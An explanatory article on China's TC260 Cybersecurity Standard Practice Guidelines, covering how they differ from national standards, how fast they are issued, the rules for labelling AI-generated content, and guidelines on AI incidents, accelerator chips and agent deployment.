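# TC260's Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines (网络安全标准实践指南) as fast-track AI rules in China

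## What are the practice guidelines, and how quickly are they issued?

The Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines (网络安全标准实践指南) are a series of Chinese technical documents on cybersecurity, data protection and artificial intelligence. The secretariat of TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issues them in its own name. Each covers one fairly narrow topic, such as how to mark AI-generated images, how to respond when a generative AI service suffers a security incident, or how to deploy an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks with some independence). The first guideline of 2021 covered the ethical risks of AI. The secretariat has repeatedly issued guidelines on AI since August 2023, when China's rules on public generative AI services took effect.

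Companies and their lawyers watch the series because a guideline can appear within weeks of its first draft, whereas a national standard must pass through several state bodies. The size of that difference depends on what one counts and on what kind of document a guideline is.

### TC260 and the bodies around it

China Law & Practice's *Requirements for Compliance Audits of Personal Information Protection* (2025) gives the committee's full English name as the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of Standardization Administration of China. The Standardization Administration, the national standards authority, issues national standards jointly with the State Administration for Market Regulation.

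The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR)'s *国家标准管理办法* (Measures for National Standards, 2022), which took effect on 1 March 2023, sets the rules for this work. Under Article 8, the standards authority sets up technical committees made up of interested parties and entrusts them with drafting, consulting on and reviewing recommended national standards. Government ministries and agencies are responsible for mandatory national standards, but may hand the drafting and technical review to a committee. The committee does not issue the standard in either case. For example, the cover and foreword of SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025) show that TC260 proposed the standard and looks after it, but SAMR and the standards authority published it.

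TC260 had produced more than 400 national standards by April 2026, with over 80 more in preparation, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. That spring the committee added a working group on AI security with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

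The secretariat runs the committee's daily business. SESEC identifies it as the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state research institute. So the guidelines the secretariat publishes come, in practice, from an institute that also drafts national standards.

Much of the demand for this work comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI. For instance, the CAC proposed a mandatory national standard on AI agents, which the AI security group discussed at its first meeting. The CAC also uses the guidelines. In November 2025 it published draft rules for a security label on internet-connected products, and in March 2026 the secretariat issued a draft guideline on consumer cameras, intended as the basis for testing under the scheme. Within weeks, according to SESEC, a TC260 working group had received a proposal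 to base a national standard on that guideline.

The committee changed its name between October 2023 and February 2024, which causes some confusion in English. It was still the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (全国信息安全标准化技术委员会) when it published the draft of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 11 October 2023. By 29 February 2024, the date on the cover of the final version, "information security" (信息安全) in the name had become "cybersecurity" (网络安全). The number 260 stayed the same, and some English trackers were still using the old name in 2026.

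### The title and the number

Taken word by word, 网络 means "network", 安全 "safety" or "security", 标准 "standard", 实践 "practice" and 指南 "guide" or "guidelines". The first two words together are the normal Chinese for "cybersecurity". Chinese does not mark plurals here or show how the nouns hang together, and translators have made different choices:

- "Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline", in USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American technology trade association in Beijing;
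- "Practice Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards", used by Mok (2023), in *Methods for Labeling Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Content*;
- "Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards Practices", in the 2025 notice from China Law & Practice, the same publication for which Mok wrote;
- "Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards", in Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023);
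- "Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards", in Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023);
- "Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards", in Digital Policy Alert's *TC 260 Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards*, an entry in a database of regulation;
- "Network Security Standard Practice Guidelines", in Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guidelines*, from the same database.

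All of these names refer to the same series. The Chinese name is closer to "guidelines for putting standards into practice", but an English reader may take the translations that put "standard" directly before "practice" to mean guidelines on standard practice.

The double meaning of 安全 matters more in AI than elsewhere, because English-speaking specialists tend to separate AI safety (harm that a system causes) from AI security (attacks on it), while Chinese titles use 安全 for both. The official English title of GB/T 45654-2025 has "security requirements", but the translation of its draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "safety requirements" for the same characters. USITO called the guideline on agents "Security Guidelines" in July 2026, and its *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* of 24 August called the one for individual users "Safety Guidelines".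 A translator's choice between the two words therefore doesn't indicate what a Chinese document covers.

A guideline's number is a safer way to identify it. TC260-PG-202515A is the guide on emergency response for generative AI services. PG evidently stands for "practice guide", 2025 is the year, and 15 appears to be the serial number within that year. By this reading, TC260-PG-20211A is the first guideline of 2021, on AI ethics, and TC260-PG-20261A is the first of 2026, on the security of AI accelerator chips. The final A looks like an edition letter, but that is a guess from the pattern. Drafts have placeholders such as "2026NA", where N stands in for the unassigned serial number.

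### What kind of document a guideline is

The fullest recent example is TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a January 2026 draft of general security guidance for organisations that use AI. In its foreword, the secretariat describes the series as "standard-related technical documents" (标准相关技术文件) that it organises, draws up and publishes. Their stated purpose is to publicise cybersecurity standards and knowledge and to give practical guidance on standardisation, on themes including laws and policies, existing standards, current topics and incidents. Apart from the committee's name, the wording matches the foreword of TC260's *个人信息跨境处理活动认证技术规范* (2022), an April 2022 draft guideline on certifying cross-border transfers of personal data. The secretariat has therefore not claimed a higher status for the series, despite the committee's change of name and the series' turn to AI.

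The drafters are more prominent institutions than "publicising knowledge" would suggest. TC260 lists 22 organisations for the January 2026 draft, with CESI first. They include the national computer emergency response centre, a CAC technical centre, information centres of the health, education and emergency ministries, and two of the largest state banks. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine are also listed. Four of the first five drafters listed for GB/T 45654-2025 also worked on this guideline. To a considerable extent, the same institutions write the guidelines and the national standards, and the two differ in who approves the text and by what steps.

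Chinese law recognises a fixed set of standards, each with its own code. Xi and Liu (2026), in *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, go through the kinds that exist in cybersecurity and give examples of each:

| Kind | Code | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | National authorities | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | National authorities | GB/T 22239-2019, baseline for graded protection of networks |
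| National guiding technical document | GB/Z | National authorities | GB/Z 41288-2022, industrial control systems |
| Industry standard | Varies, e.g. GA/T | A ministry | GA/T 2182-2024, testing of critical infrastructure |
| Local standard | DB and a regional number | A local government | DB11/T 1654-2019, incident handling in Beijing |
| Group standard | T/ | An association or alliance | T/CIE 216-2024, network "immunity" framework |
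| Enterprise standard | Q/ | A company | Q/YD 016-2020, a security testing system |

Xi and Liu searched the national standards platform for the Chinese terms for "cybersecurity" and "information security" and found 568 national standards, 338 industry standards, 108 local standards and more than 400 group standards. Only five of the national standards were mandatory. The practice guidelines fall outside this classification. They carry none of its codes, and neither the standards authority nor a ministry issues them.

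The document type with the most similar name is the GB/Z, whose Chinese name also contains the words "technical document". Under Article 17 of the State Administration for Market Regulation's Measures, the authorities can use a GB/Z for technology that is still developing, which would seem to suit AI well. But unlike a practice guideline, a GB/Z is produced and numbered within the national standards system.

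TC260 also has a separate second series outside the national system, with numbers such as TC260-003 and TC260-005, which some English sources also call practice guidelines. TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), is labeled on its cover as a "technical document" (技术文件) of the committee, and the committee itself issued it. Practice guidelines have PG in their numbers, and the secretariat issues them.

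### The road to a national standard, and the shorter one

Anyone may suggest a recommended national standard. If the technical committee takes up the suggestion, it sends an application and a first draft to the standards authority through the responsible ministry or industry association. The authority has a specialist body assess the application, then announces the planned project to the public, generally for at least 30 days, before adding it to its official plan.

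Drafting proper starts only then. A working group prepares a text and an explanatory memorandum, and both go out for public comment, generally for at least 60 days. The committee works through the comments and reviews the revised text at a meeting. The file then goes back up through the ministry or association, a review body checks it again, and the authority approves, numbers and publishes the standard. Under Article 25 of the State Administration for Market Regulation's Measures, the period from official plan to submission for approval should normally be no more than 18 months for a recommended standard and 24 for a mandatory one, with possible extensions of six and twelve months. A transition period follows before the standard takes effect. The authorities may shorten these limits when a standard is needed to respond to a sudden emergency.

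Much less is public about how a guideline is produced. On 21 October 2024, TC260 adopted rules for drafting and managing the series, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*, but that entry gives only their purpose, not stages or deadlines. In the steps visible to the public, the secretariat posts a draft, takes comments and issues the final text. A guideline needs neither a project notice nor a number from the standards authority.

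The comment periods are short and by now fairly regular. The secretariat allowed 14 days for a guideline on academic service platforms in autumn 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Closes consultation on Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines*) and 14 days for three drafts on wiping data from devices (USITO, *TC260 Released Three Draft Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines*, 2026). Most of the AI guidelines had comment periods within a day or two of that. The exception is the 2023 guideline on labelling AI content, for which comments closed after three days. The 2025 rules on provider codes (identifiers for companies that must label AI content) had a 13-day comment period, but eight of those days fell during the Spring Festival holiday.

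### How fast is fast?

Five AI guidelines have firm dates for both the first public draft and the final text. They are listed here alongside two national standards on AI.

| Document | Public draft | Days for comment | Issued | Days from draft to issue | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline: content labelling | 8 Aug 2023 | 3 | 25 Aug 2023 | 17 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Guideline: provider coding rules | 23 Jan 2025 | 13 | 14 Mar 2025 | 50 | Digital Policy Alert |
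| Guideline: labelling metadata | 24 Jun 2025 | 12 | 28 Aug 2025 | 65 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Guideline: agents | 31 Mar 2026 | 15 | 1 Jul 2026 | 92 | Digital Policy Alert, USITO |
| Guideline: individual users | 13 Jan 2026 | 14 | 24 Aug 2026 | 223 | Digital Policy Alert, USITO |
| GB 45438-2025: content labelling | 14 Sep 2024 | 60 | 28 Feb 2025 | 167 | Digital Policy Alert, standard's cover |
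| GB/T 45654-2025: generative AI services | 17 May 2024 | 60 is the usual minimum | 25 Apr 2025 | 343 | State Administration for Market Regulation, standard's cover |

Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard Labeling method for content* lists 14 March 2025 as the adoption date of GB 45438-2025, but the cover of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) is dated 28 February. The table uses the cover date. With the later date, the interval would be 181 days.

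Four of the five guidelines came out faster than either standard. The exception, the guideline for individual users, took 223 days, almost two months longer than the mandatory labelling standard. The secretariat can therefore issue guidelines quickly, and often has, but it does not always do so. The later guidelines in the table also took longer than the earlier ones, though five cases are too few to establish a trend.

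The pace may well depend on when related legal rules take effect. The 2023 labelling guideline appeared ten days after the generative AI rules took effect, and the metadata guideline appeared four days before the 2025 labelling rules did. The advice to individual users had no comparable date. This is an inference from the timing, and the agents guideline fits it only loosely. A product seems to have prompted that guideline. The draft covered agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program, and the secretariat widened the title to intelligent agents in general for the final version.

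The shorter comment period explains only part of the gap. GB 45438-2025 was open for comment for 60 days and was published 107 days after that. The metadata guideline was open for 12 days and was published 53 days later. It therefore spent 48 fewer days in consultation and 54 fewer in the stage that followed, when a national standard still has to go through the committee's review meeting and outside approvals.

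The gap is wider than the table shows, for two reasons. The first is that the table counts days only from the public draft. By then, a national standard has already gone through application, assessment, project notice and planning. The secretariat must also prepare its guidelines, but it does not have to wait for another body to approve the project. The earlier history of GB/T 45654-2025 is partly visible because TC260 published a draft of TC260-003, with the same Chinese title, in October 2023. Counted from then, the standard took more than eighteen months.

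The second is the wait between publication and taking effect. GB 45438-2025 took effect on 1 September 2025, 352 days after its public draft, and GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025, 533 days after its public draft. The trackers record no later effective date for the guidelines.

The most direct comparison is on AI agents, where work on a guideline and a mandatory standard overlapped. In the week of 31 March 2026, the secretariat published its draft guideline, and members at TC260's meetings in Zhuhai discussed the CAC's proposal for a mandatory standard on agent applications. SESEC reports that the proposal met resistance because the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and some participants feared that premature binding rules would hold back innovation. The guideline came out three months later. The working group's leaders expected another mandatory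 standard discussed at the same meetings, on AI companions and similar human-like services, to be approved for publication in April 2027.

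## How did AI content labelling move from a guideline to a mandatory standard?

Chinese regulators required companies to label AI-generated content before they specified how. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) traces the requirement to 2019 rules on online audio and video, which called for "prominent" labels without defining the word. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, introduced the distinction between explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data where users do not readily notice them. Every later text has kept this distinction.

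The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Their only instruction on labelling was to follow the Deep Synthesis Provisions, so providers of chatbots and image generators had to label content but had no technical method for doing so. The TC260 secretariat supplied one ten days later in guideline TC260-PG-20233A.

### The method of August 2023

Under the guideline, as Inside Privacy (2023) describes it, a chat provider constantly displays a notice such as "Generated by AI" below the output or the input box, or in faint text across the background. The guideline suggests 90% transparency for background text, which keeps it legible but unobtrusive. In an image or video, the notice appears inside the picture, preferably in a corner, and covers at least 0.3% of the picture or is at least 20 pixels high. If a service switches from a human to an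 AI and users might not realise, the provider must tell them in writing or speech.

The harder demand concerned hidden watermarks. These are changes to the pixels or the sound that people cannot perceive but software can detect. The guideline asked for one in every generated image, video and audio file, carrying at least the provider's name, and set out how much of a file must be enough to recover it:

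- any part of an image that covers more than half its area and measures at least 384×384 pixels;
- any five continuous seconds of a video;
- any ten continuous seconds of audio.

The provider also needed a tool that could read the watermark. Generated files had to carry a short metadata record, headed "AIGC" (AI-generated content), with the provider, the time and a content ID.

### What the Measures and the standard changed

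On 14 March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other bodies published the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (CAC, *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content*, 2025). The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, dated two weeks earlier, was released alongside the Measures, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. In the CAC's published answers to reporters, an official said that the Measures set out who is responsible for what and the standard gives the method.

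Responsibility for the labelling method had also moved away from the secretariat. The foreword of GB 45438-2025 names the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the CAC's Party title) as the body that proposed the standard and is responsible for it.

| Point | Guideline, August 2023 | Labelling Measures and GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Generative AI providers | Providers, platforms, app stores and users |
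| Size of the text on an image | At least 0.3% of the picture, or 20 pixels high | Height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Place on an image | In the picture, preferably a corner | An edge or corner |
| Video | As for images | As for images, in the opening frame, for at least 2 seconds |
| Audible label in audio | Only when a human service hands over to AI | Spoken notice, or "AI" in Morse code |
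| Written text | Notice on the page | Notice on the page, or words or an "AI" mark in the text itself |
| Hidden watermark | Asked for in images, video and audio | Encouraged |
| Metadata | Provider, time, content ID | Seven fields, with no time field |

The wording requirements also became stricter. A written notice on an image must now contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". According to Yu Yonghe, the head of the CAC's technology bureau, whose article appears in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the drafters allowed lighter options for text and sound to avoid spoiling short audio clips and passages of text, and modelled the "AI" corner mark on the trademark sign "TM".

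Visible labels are compulsory only for services that might confuse or mislead the public, and the standard gives chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping and text-to-image tools as examples. Metadata labels are compulsory whether or not a service might mislead the public. Under Article 9 of the Measures, a provider may also omit the visible label, but not the metadata, when a user requests it, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

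The mandatory standard is stricter than the guideline on visible labels but more lenient on hidden watermarks, which went from requested to optional. Article 5 of the Measures "encourages" them, and the standard permits them but states in its first annex that it does not require them. The CAC official explained that watermarking multimedia files was still technically difficult and might raise companies' costs. Yu adds that many small and medium-sized websites lacked the skills for it. Without a watermark, a hidden label is easier to lose. A watermark is part of the picture itself and can survive cropping, while metadata is stored alongside the picture, and OCPL notes that a screenshot or a change of format can remove it.

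The largest addition concerns platforms that distribute content, which the 2023 guideline did not cover. Article 6 of the Measures sorts uploads into three groups, and the standard assigns each group a value in the file's "Label" field.

| What the platform finds | What it tells the public | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
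| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

Platforms must also give uploaders a way to declare AI content and remind them to use it. Users must declare AI content, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label or supply tools for doing so. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling documents.

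It is less clear how far platforms must go to find unlabelled material. Zhang Linghan, a law professor cited in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, recalled that this question received considerable attention during drafting. OCPL writes that platforms "must actively detect" AI content. Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory, out of regard for what platforms can manage. Article 6 fits Yu's account better, because it specifies what a platform must do once it has detected traces, but not how much it must search or how often it must succeed.

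### One image under both sets of rules

The guideline required the notice on an image to cover 0.3% of the image's area or be 20 pixels high. In a 1920×1080 image, 0.3% is about 6,221 pixels. The short notice "AI生成" ("AI-generated") is roughly three times as wide as it is high, so meeting the area requirement would have required text about 46 pixels high. A provider could instead use text 20 pixels high, which would have covered only about 1,200 pixels, or 0.06% of the image.

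GB 45438-2025 sets the minimum text height at 5 per cent of the image's shortest side. When that side is 1,080 pixels, the minimum is 54 pixels. At that height, the same notice covers about 8,750 pixels, seven times as much as the smallest version the guideline allowed. For a 3840×2160 image, the minimum rises to 108 pixels, whereas the guideline's minimum would still be 20. The standard allows text less than 20 pixels high only when the shortest side is under 400 pixels.

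If someone cropped the image to its left-hand 961 columns, keeping just over half its area, the provider's tool should still have found the full hidden watermark in that piece. The 384-pixel condition makes no difference here because any rectangle covering more than half of this image exceeds that size, but it matters for images whose shorter side is below 768 pixels. Since September 2025, the provider has been free to leave the watermark out.

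A company that had followed the guideline exactly, with 20-pixel text and a three-field record, would therefore have failed the standard's requirements for both the text and the record. A company that meets only the standard's minimum would satisfy the guideline's rule on visible text for this image, but not its rule on the watermark.

### Guidelines as a supplement to the standard

The secretariat kept issuing labelling guidelines after the mandatory standard was in place. Yu describes the result as a "1+1+N" system, with one set of Measures, one standard and a growing number of guidelines that give technical solutions for particular companies and file types.

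The earliest of them appeared on the same day as the Measures. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*, it sets rules for the codes of companies that generate or distribute content. Under the standard, the metadata can identify a company by either its name or its code. These fields should also consist mainly of basic Latin letters, digits and symbols, which a name in Chinese characters does not fit. That is a practical reason to prefer a code, although neither text states it.

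Six more guidelines followed on 28 August 2025. Four cover metadata in text, image, audio and video files, one covers the protection of that metadata, and one covers detection. They fill a gap in GB 45438-2025, which specifies the metadata fields but not where to store them in each type of file. File formats store metadata differently, and a platform can check a label only if it knows where the label is stored.

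Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes how an AI service adds a metadata record to an image file. The service sets "Label" to 1, then puts its name or code in "ContentProducer" and a unique number for the image in "ProduceID". Because no platform has handled the file yet, it repeats those two values in "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID". Two reserved fields are available for security data. The service then wraps the record in XMP, a widely used format for descriptive data in files, under TC260's own namespace so that the field names cannot clash with others. Finally, it writes the result into the APP1 segment of a JPEG, an iTXt block in a PNG or an application extension in a GIF, which leaves the visible image unchanged. The guideline also includes sample Python code and some alternative locations for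 the record.

When somebody uploads the image, the platform reads the record, shows its notice and enters its own code and number as the distributor. The standard allows only one record per file, and Yu explains that it keeps only the latest platform's details to save storage and processing. An investigator can therefore see where an image was made and where it was last posted, but not where it was posted in between.

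A plain record of this kind is easy to falsify, so the standard includes the reserved fields. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* describes a common format for filling them, called "SecurityData". The provider computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the content, and signs it digitally. If someone edits the record or copies it onto a different picture, the signature or the hash no longer matches. This exposes false labels but doesn't help when a file has lost its label altogether.

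The detection guideline covers such files. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* links it to the "suspected" group and describes its contents as recommendations on designing, developing, using and testing detection technology for text, images, audio and video. OCPL finds it "notably vague" and notes that China has no standard in force for how accurate a platform's detection must be. In the guideline on images, the secretariat could specify exactly where in a file the label goes because the AI company controls what it writes there, but there is no comparably settled method for recognising unlabelled content.

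Yu wrote in February 2026 that further labelling guidelines would cover AI agents and virtual humans, and that work on watermarks would continue.

### Do services and platforms apply the labels?

The authorities have reported the largest numbers. By Yu's count, four months after the rules took effect, services including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen and Wenxin had labelled more than 150 billion items, and platforms including Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million. On the first anniversary, MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026) reported, citing Beijing's regulator, that 68 large companies in the city used both kinds of label and had labelled 597 billion items when they were generated and over 800 million when they were distributed.

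These totals show that labelling happens on a very large scale. They are not compliance rates, because nobody has compared them with the number of items that should have been labelled. The wide gap between the two stages is little evidence for or against compliance, since most chatbot output never reaches a social platform. The two sets of figures may also cover different companies, so the rise from one to the other is only a rough guide to growth.

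Yu also cites a survey of internet users that TC260's secretariat ran one month after the rules took effect. Of the respondents, 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news and video sites, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. Yu does not say how many people responded or how the secretariat chose them, and the secretariat had helped to build the system it was asking about.

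A newspaper test comes closer to measuring what platforms do. In *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, published by *Southern Metropolis Daily* in June, 尹 (2026) reports that reporters generated several sets of pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them from test accounts without declaring them as AI-generated. Every platform they tried labelled the unaltered pictures within ten minutes, but the labels did not appear on copies altered with cheap commercial tools. Experts interviewed by the newspaper explained that closely analysing every upload would take a lot of computing power and slow down posting. The test covered only one kind of picture and a handful of platforms, so it cannot give a detection rate, but it suggests that the system works well on unaltered files and poorly when people try to evade it.

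OCPL gives a less favourable view, based on content already online. In early June 2026, after successive enforcement campaigns, many clearly AI-generated videos on WeChat's video channels and Xiaohongshu (also known as Rednote) still had no label. This was one researcher's observation, without a defined sample, and it may well overstate the problem, since an observer notices crude fakes and cannot count the AI videos that pass for real. The difficulty of detecting AI content is better documented. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-made images and 55% on real images with AI edits.

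In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI, had not labelled content properly, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026). It summoned the companies, ordered corrections and imposed unspecified penalties. Two months earlier Yu had written that mainstream services largely complied, and had named ByteDance's Doubao as an example. Both can be true, but the case shows that compliance varied even within one company. Jimeng AI also shows the commercial appeal of Article 9. According to OCPL, it puts a visible mark on images for free users but not for paying users.

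Regulators have since relied more on uploaders to label content. In March 2026, China Daily (2026) reported that six major platforms had added labels to about 600,000 existing videos and removed more than 37,000 that were misleading or staged. According to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), the CAC told platforms in May to make labelling a compulsory step before anyone can publish a short video. The labels cover fictional scenes as well as AI content, so the March totals are not a count of AI videos.

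Platforms also mistake human work for AI content, and these errors are harder to count. OCPL describes digital artists who livestream themselves working to prove they didn't use AI, and writers whom platforms flagged for following a popular template. In November 2026 the Beijing Internet Court made public a case in which a user had sued a platform for treating original work as unlabelled AI content, as 上游新闻's *原创内容被判"AI生成未标识" 用户把平台告了* (2026) reported.

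## What do the guidelines ask of AI beyond labelling?

The secretariat's first AI guideline, TC260-PG-20211A of 2021, gave advice on preventing ethical risks. TC260's January 2026 draft of general principles for organisations that use AI still refers them to this guideline for weighing the ethical effects of a planned application and deciding whether it is justified.

The draft also lists the eight national standards and three practice guidelines an organisation needs to apply it. The guidelines cover ethics, incident response and AI chips. The draft names no national standard on ethics, so the 2021 ethics guideline effectively serves as one. Other guidelines supplement an existing national standard or precede one still in preparation.

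| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Relation to national standards |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical risks | Final, 2021 | Stands in for one |
| Incidents at generative AI services | Final, September 2025 | Supplements two general standards on incidents |
| AI accelerator chips | Final, January 2026 | Supplements a standard on computing platforms |
| Deployment and use of agents | Final, July 2026 | Precedes a mandatory standard |
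| Interaction between agents | Draft, July 2026 | Would supplement seven standards on connecting agents |
| General principles for organisations | Draft, January 2026 | Would supplement several standards and precede one on risk levels |
| Healthcare and education | Drafts, June 2026 | Would stand in for sector standards |
| Individual users | Final, August 2026 | Stands alone as advice |

### Incidents at generative AI services

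In September 2025 the secretariat issued TC260-PG-202515A, on how to respond to security incidents at generative AI services. It is for providers and the government departments that handle such incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. A chatbot's harmful answer can therefore count as a security incident.

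The severity of an incident depends on the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The December 2024 draft had four grades, which Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* translates as particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. Under the final text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, a provider reports incidents of level 3 and above immediately and less serious ones routinely. If the guide follows the usual Chinese numbering, from level 1 (the most serious) to level 4, only "general" incidents are exempt from immediate reporting.

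The response has four stages:

1. During preparation, the provider writes plans for each category and level of incident, sets up a response team, trains it and holds drills. It also compiles a knowledge base of risks and libraries of keywords, secures its data and systems, and arranges outside cooperation.
2. During monitoring and early warning, it analyses data from the service and runs automatic alerts.
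3. During the response itself, staff assess the incident, activate the matching plan, investigate and deal with the problem, then restore the service and test it.
4. During review and improvement, the provider evaluates its performance, runs simulations and records what it has learned.

Most of this would suit any online service, and the secretariat based it on existing national standards. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) traces the categories to GB/T 20986-2023 and the management measures for preparation to GB/T 20985.1-2017. The guideline applies those general rules to generative AI. The January 2026 draft would widen the guideline's use by referring organisations to it when they plan for emergencies in any AI application, including those that generate no content.

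### AI accelerator chips

TC260-PG-20261A is a technical specification for the security functions of AI accelerators, the processors (such as GPUs) that do the heavy computation for AI models. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 January 2026. The draft general principles refer organisations choosing computing capacity to this specification.

Forty-five days earlier, the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body, had issued a group standard with almost the same title, *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (T/CSAC 024-2025). CESI, the institute that houses TC260's secretariat, co-proposed the group standard and heads its list of drafters. The list also includes the Chinese chip designers Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame and T-Head, but no foreign chip company. The two documents probably overlap heavily, since they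 share a subject and CESI had a role in both, but a particular requirement in one may not appear in the other. Their scope may also differ, because the guideline's title does not limit it to data centres.

The group standard contains 19 requirements in seven areas. A chip must meet eleven of them to conform, and the other eight are recommendations. The compulsory ones are mostly basic protections:

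- The chip has a unique identifier, and its maker can close the interfaces that engineers use for debugging.
- Nobody can reach the chip's internal memory by going around its protections.
- The firmware, the chip's built-in software, contains no high-risk vulnerability that a recognised database published more than six months earlier.
- The chip rejects altered firmware and refuses to return to an older version.
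- Keys and similar secrets sit in protected storage on the chip.

The group standard also explains how to test each point. For instance, a tester cuts the power during a firmware update and checks whether the chip can repair itself and start normally.

The group standard only recommends the stronger defences. One is resistance to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret key from physical traces such as timing or power use. The test for it requires at least 100,000 measurements. Another is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects a model and its data while the chip is processing them. A chip can conform without either defence, so a buyer who needs them has to check for them separately.

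The group standard took effect on 28 May 2026, more than four months after the guideline appeared. The closest national standard is GB/T 45958-2025, a security framework for AI computing platforms. It has been in force since 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing*. This framework covers whole platforms, and the guideline supplements it with specifications for the chip.

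### Agents

OpenClaw, the program that prompted the secretariat's first draft on agents, is open-source software released in November 2025. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes it as an autonomous personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can research a subject across several websites, draft emails and coordinate schedules. With extensions, it can also answer customers' enquiries and take data from a company's internal dashboards.

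Such work requires wide access to a computer. AIIA, a Chinese AI industry alliance, says in an April 2026 guide that OpenClaw has system-level permissions, so it can run commands, open files and control a browser. By then, Chinese AI companies and cloud providers were offering one-click installation, and organisations in finance, manufacturing and government were running trials. Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet. An attacker who takes control of an installation could do whatever its owner has allowed the agent to do.

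On 22 March 2026, the national computer emergency response centre and the Cyber Security Association responded with advice for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. The secretariat's draft followed nine days later.

#### From OpenClaw to agents in general

The clearest change from the draft to the final text is its broader scope. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* describes the draft as security requirements for open-source agents such as OpenClaw. The final text of 1 July covers agents based on large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment*. The guideline therefore also applies to companies that buy closed commercial agents.

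A wider scope needs a workable definition of an agent. In May 2026 the CAC and two economic ministries defined one in a joint policy document as an intelligent system that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and act (quoted in Zhao Jingwu, 2026, *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*). The timing suggests this definition helped the secretariat to drop the product name, although neither side has linked the two.

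English summaries differ on the intended readers. Digital Policy Alert mentions organisations, while USITO also includes individuals.

#### From assessment to shutdown

MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) outlines what an organisation must do at each point in an agent's life:

- It assesses the agent's security before putting it into use.
- It completes security hardening before deployment, which means removing weaknesses from the software and the system around it.
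- It keeps the agent under strict permission controls throughout.
- It securely erases all the data when it retires the agent.

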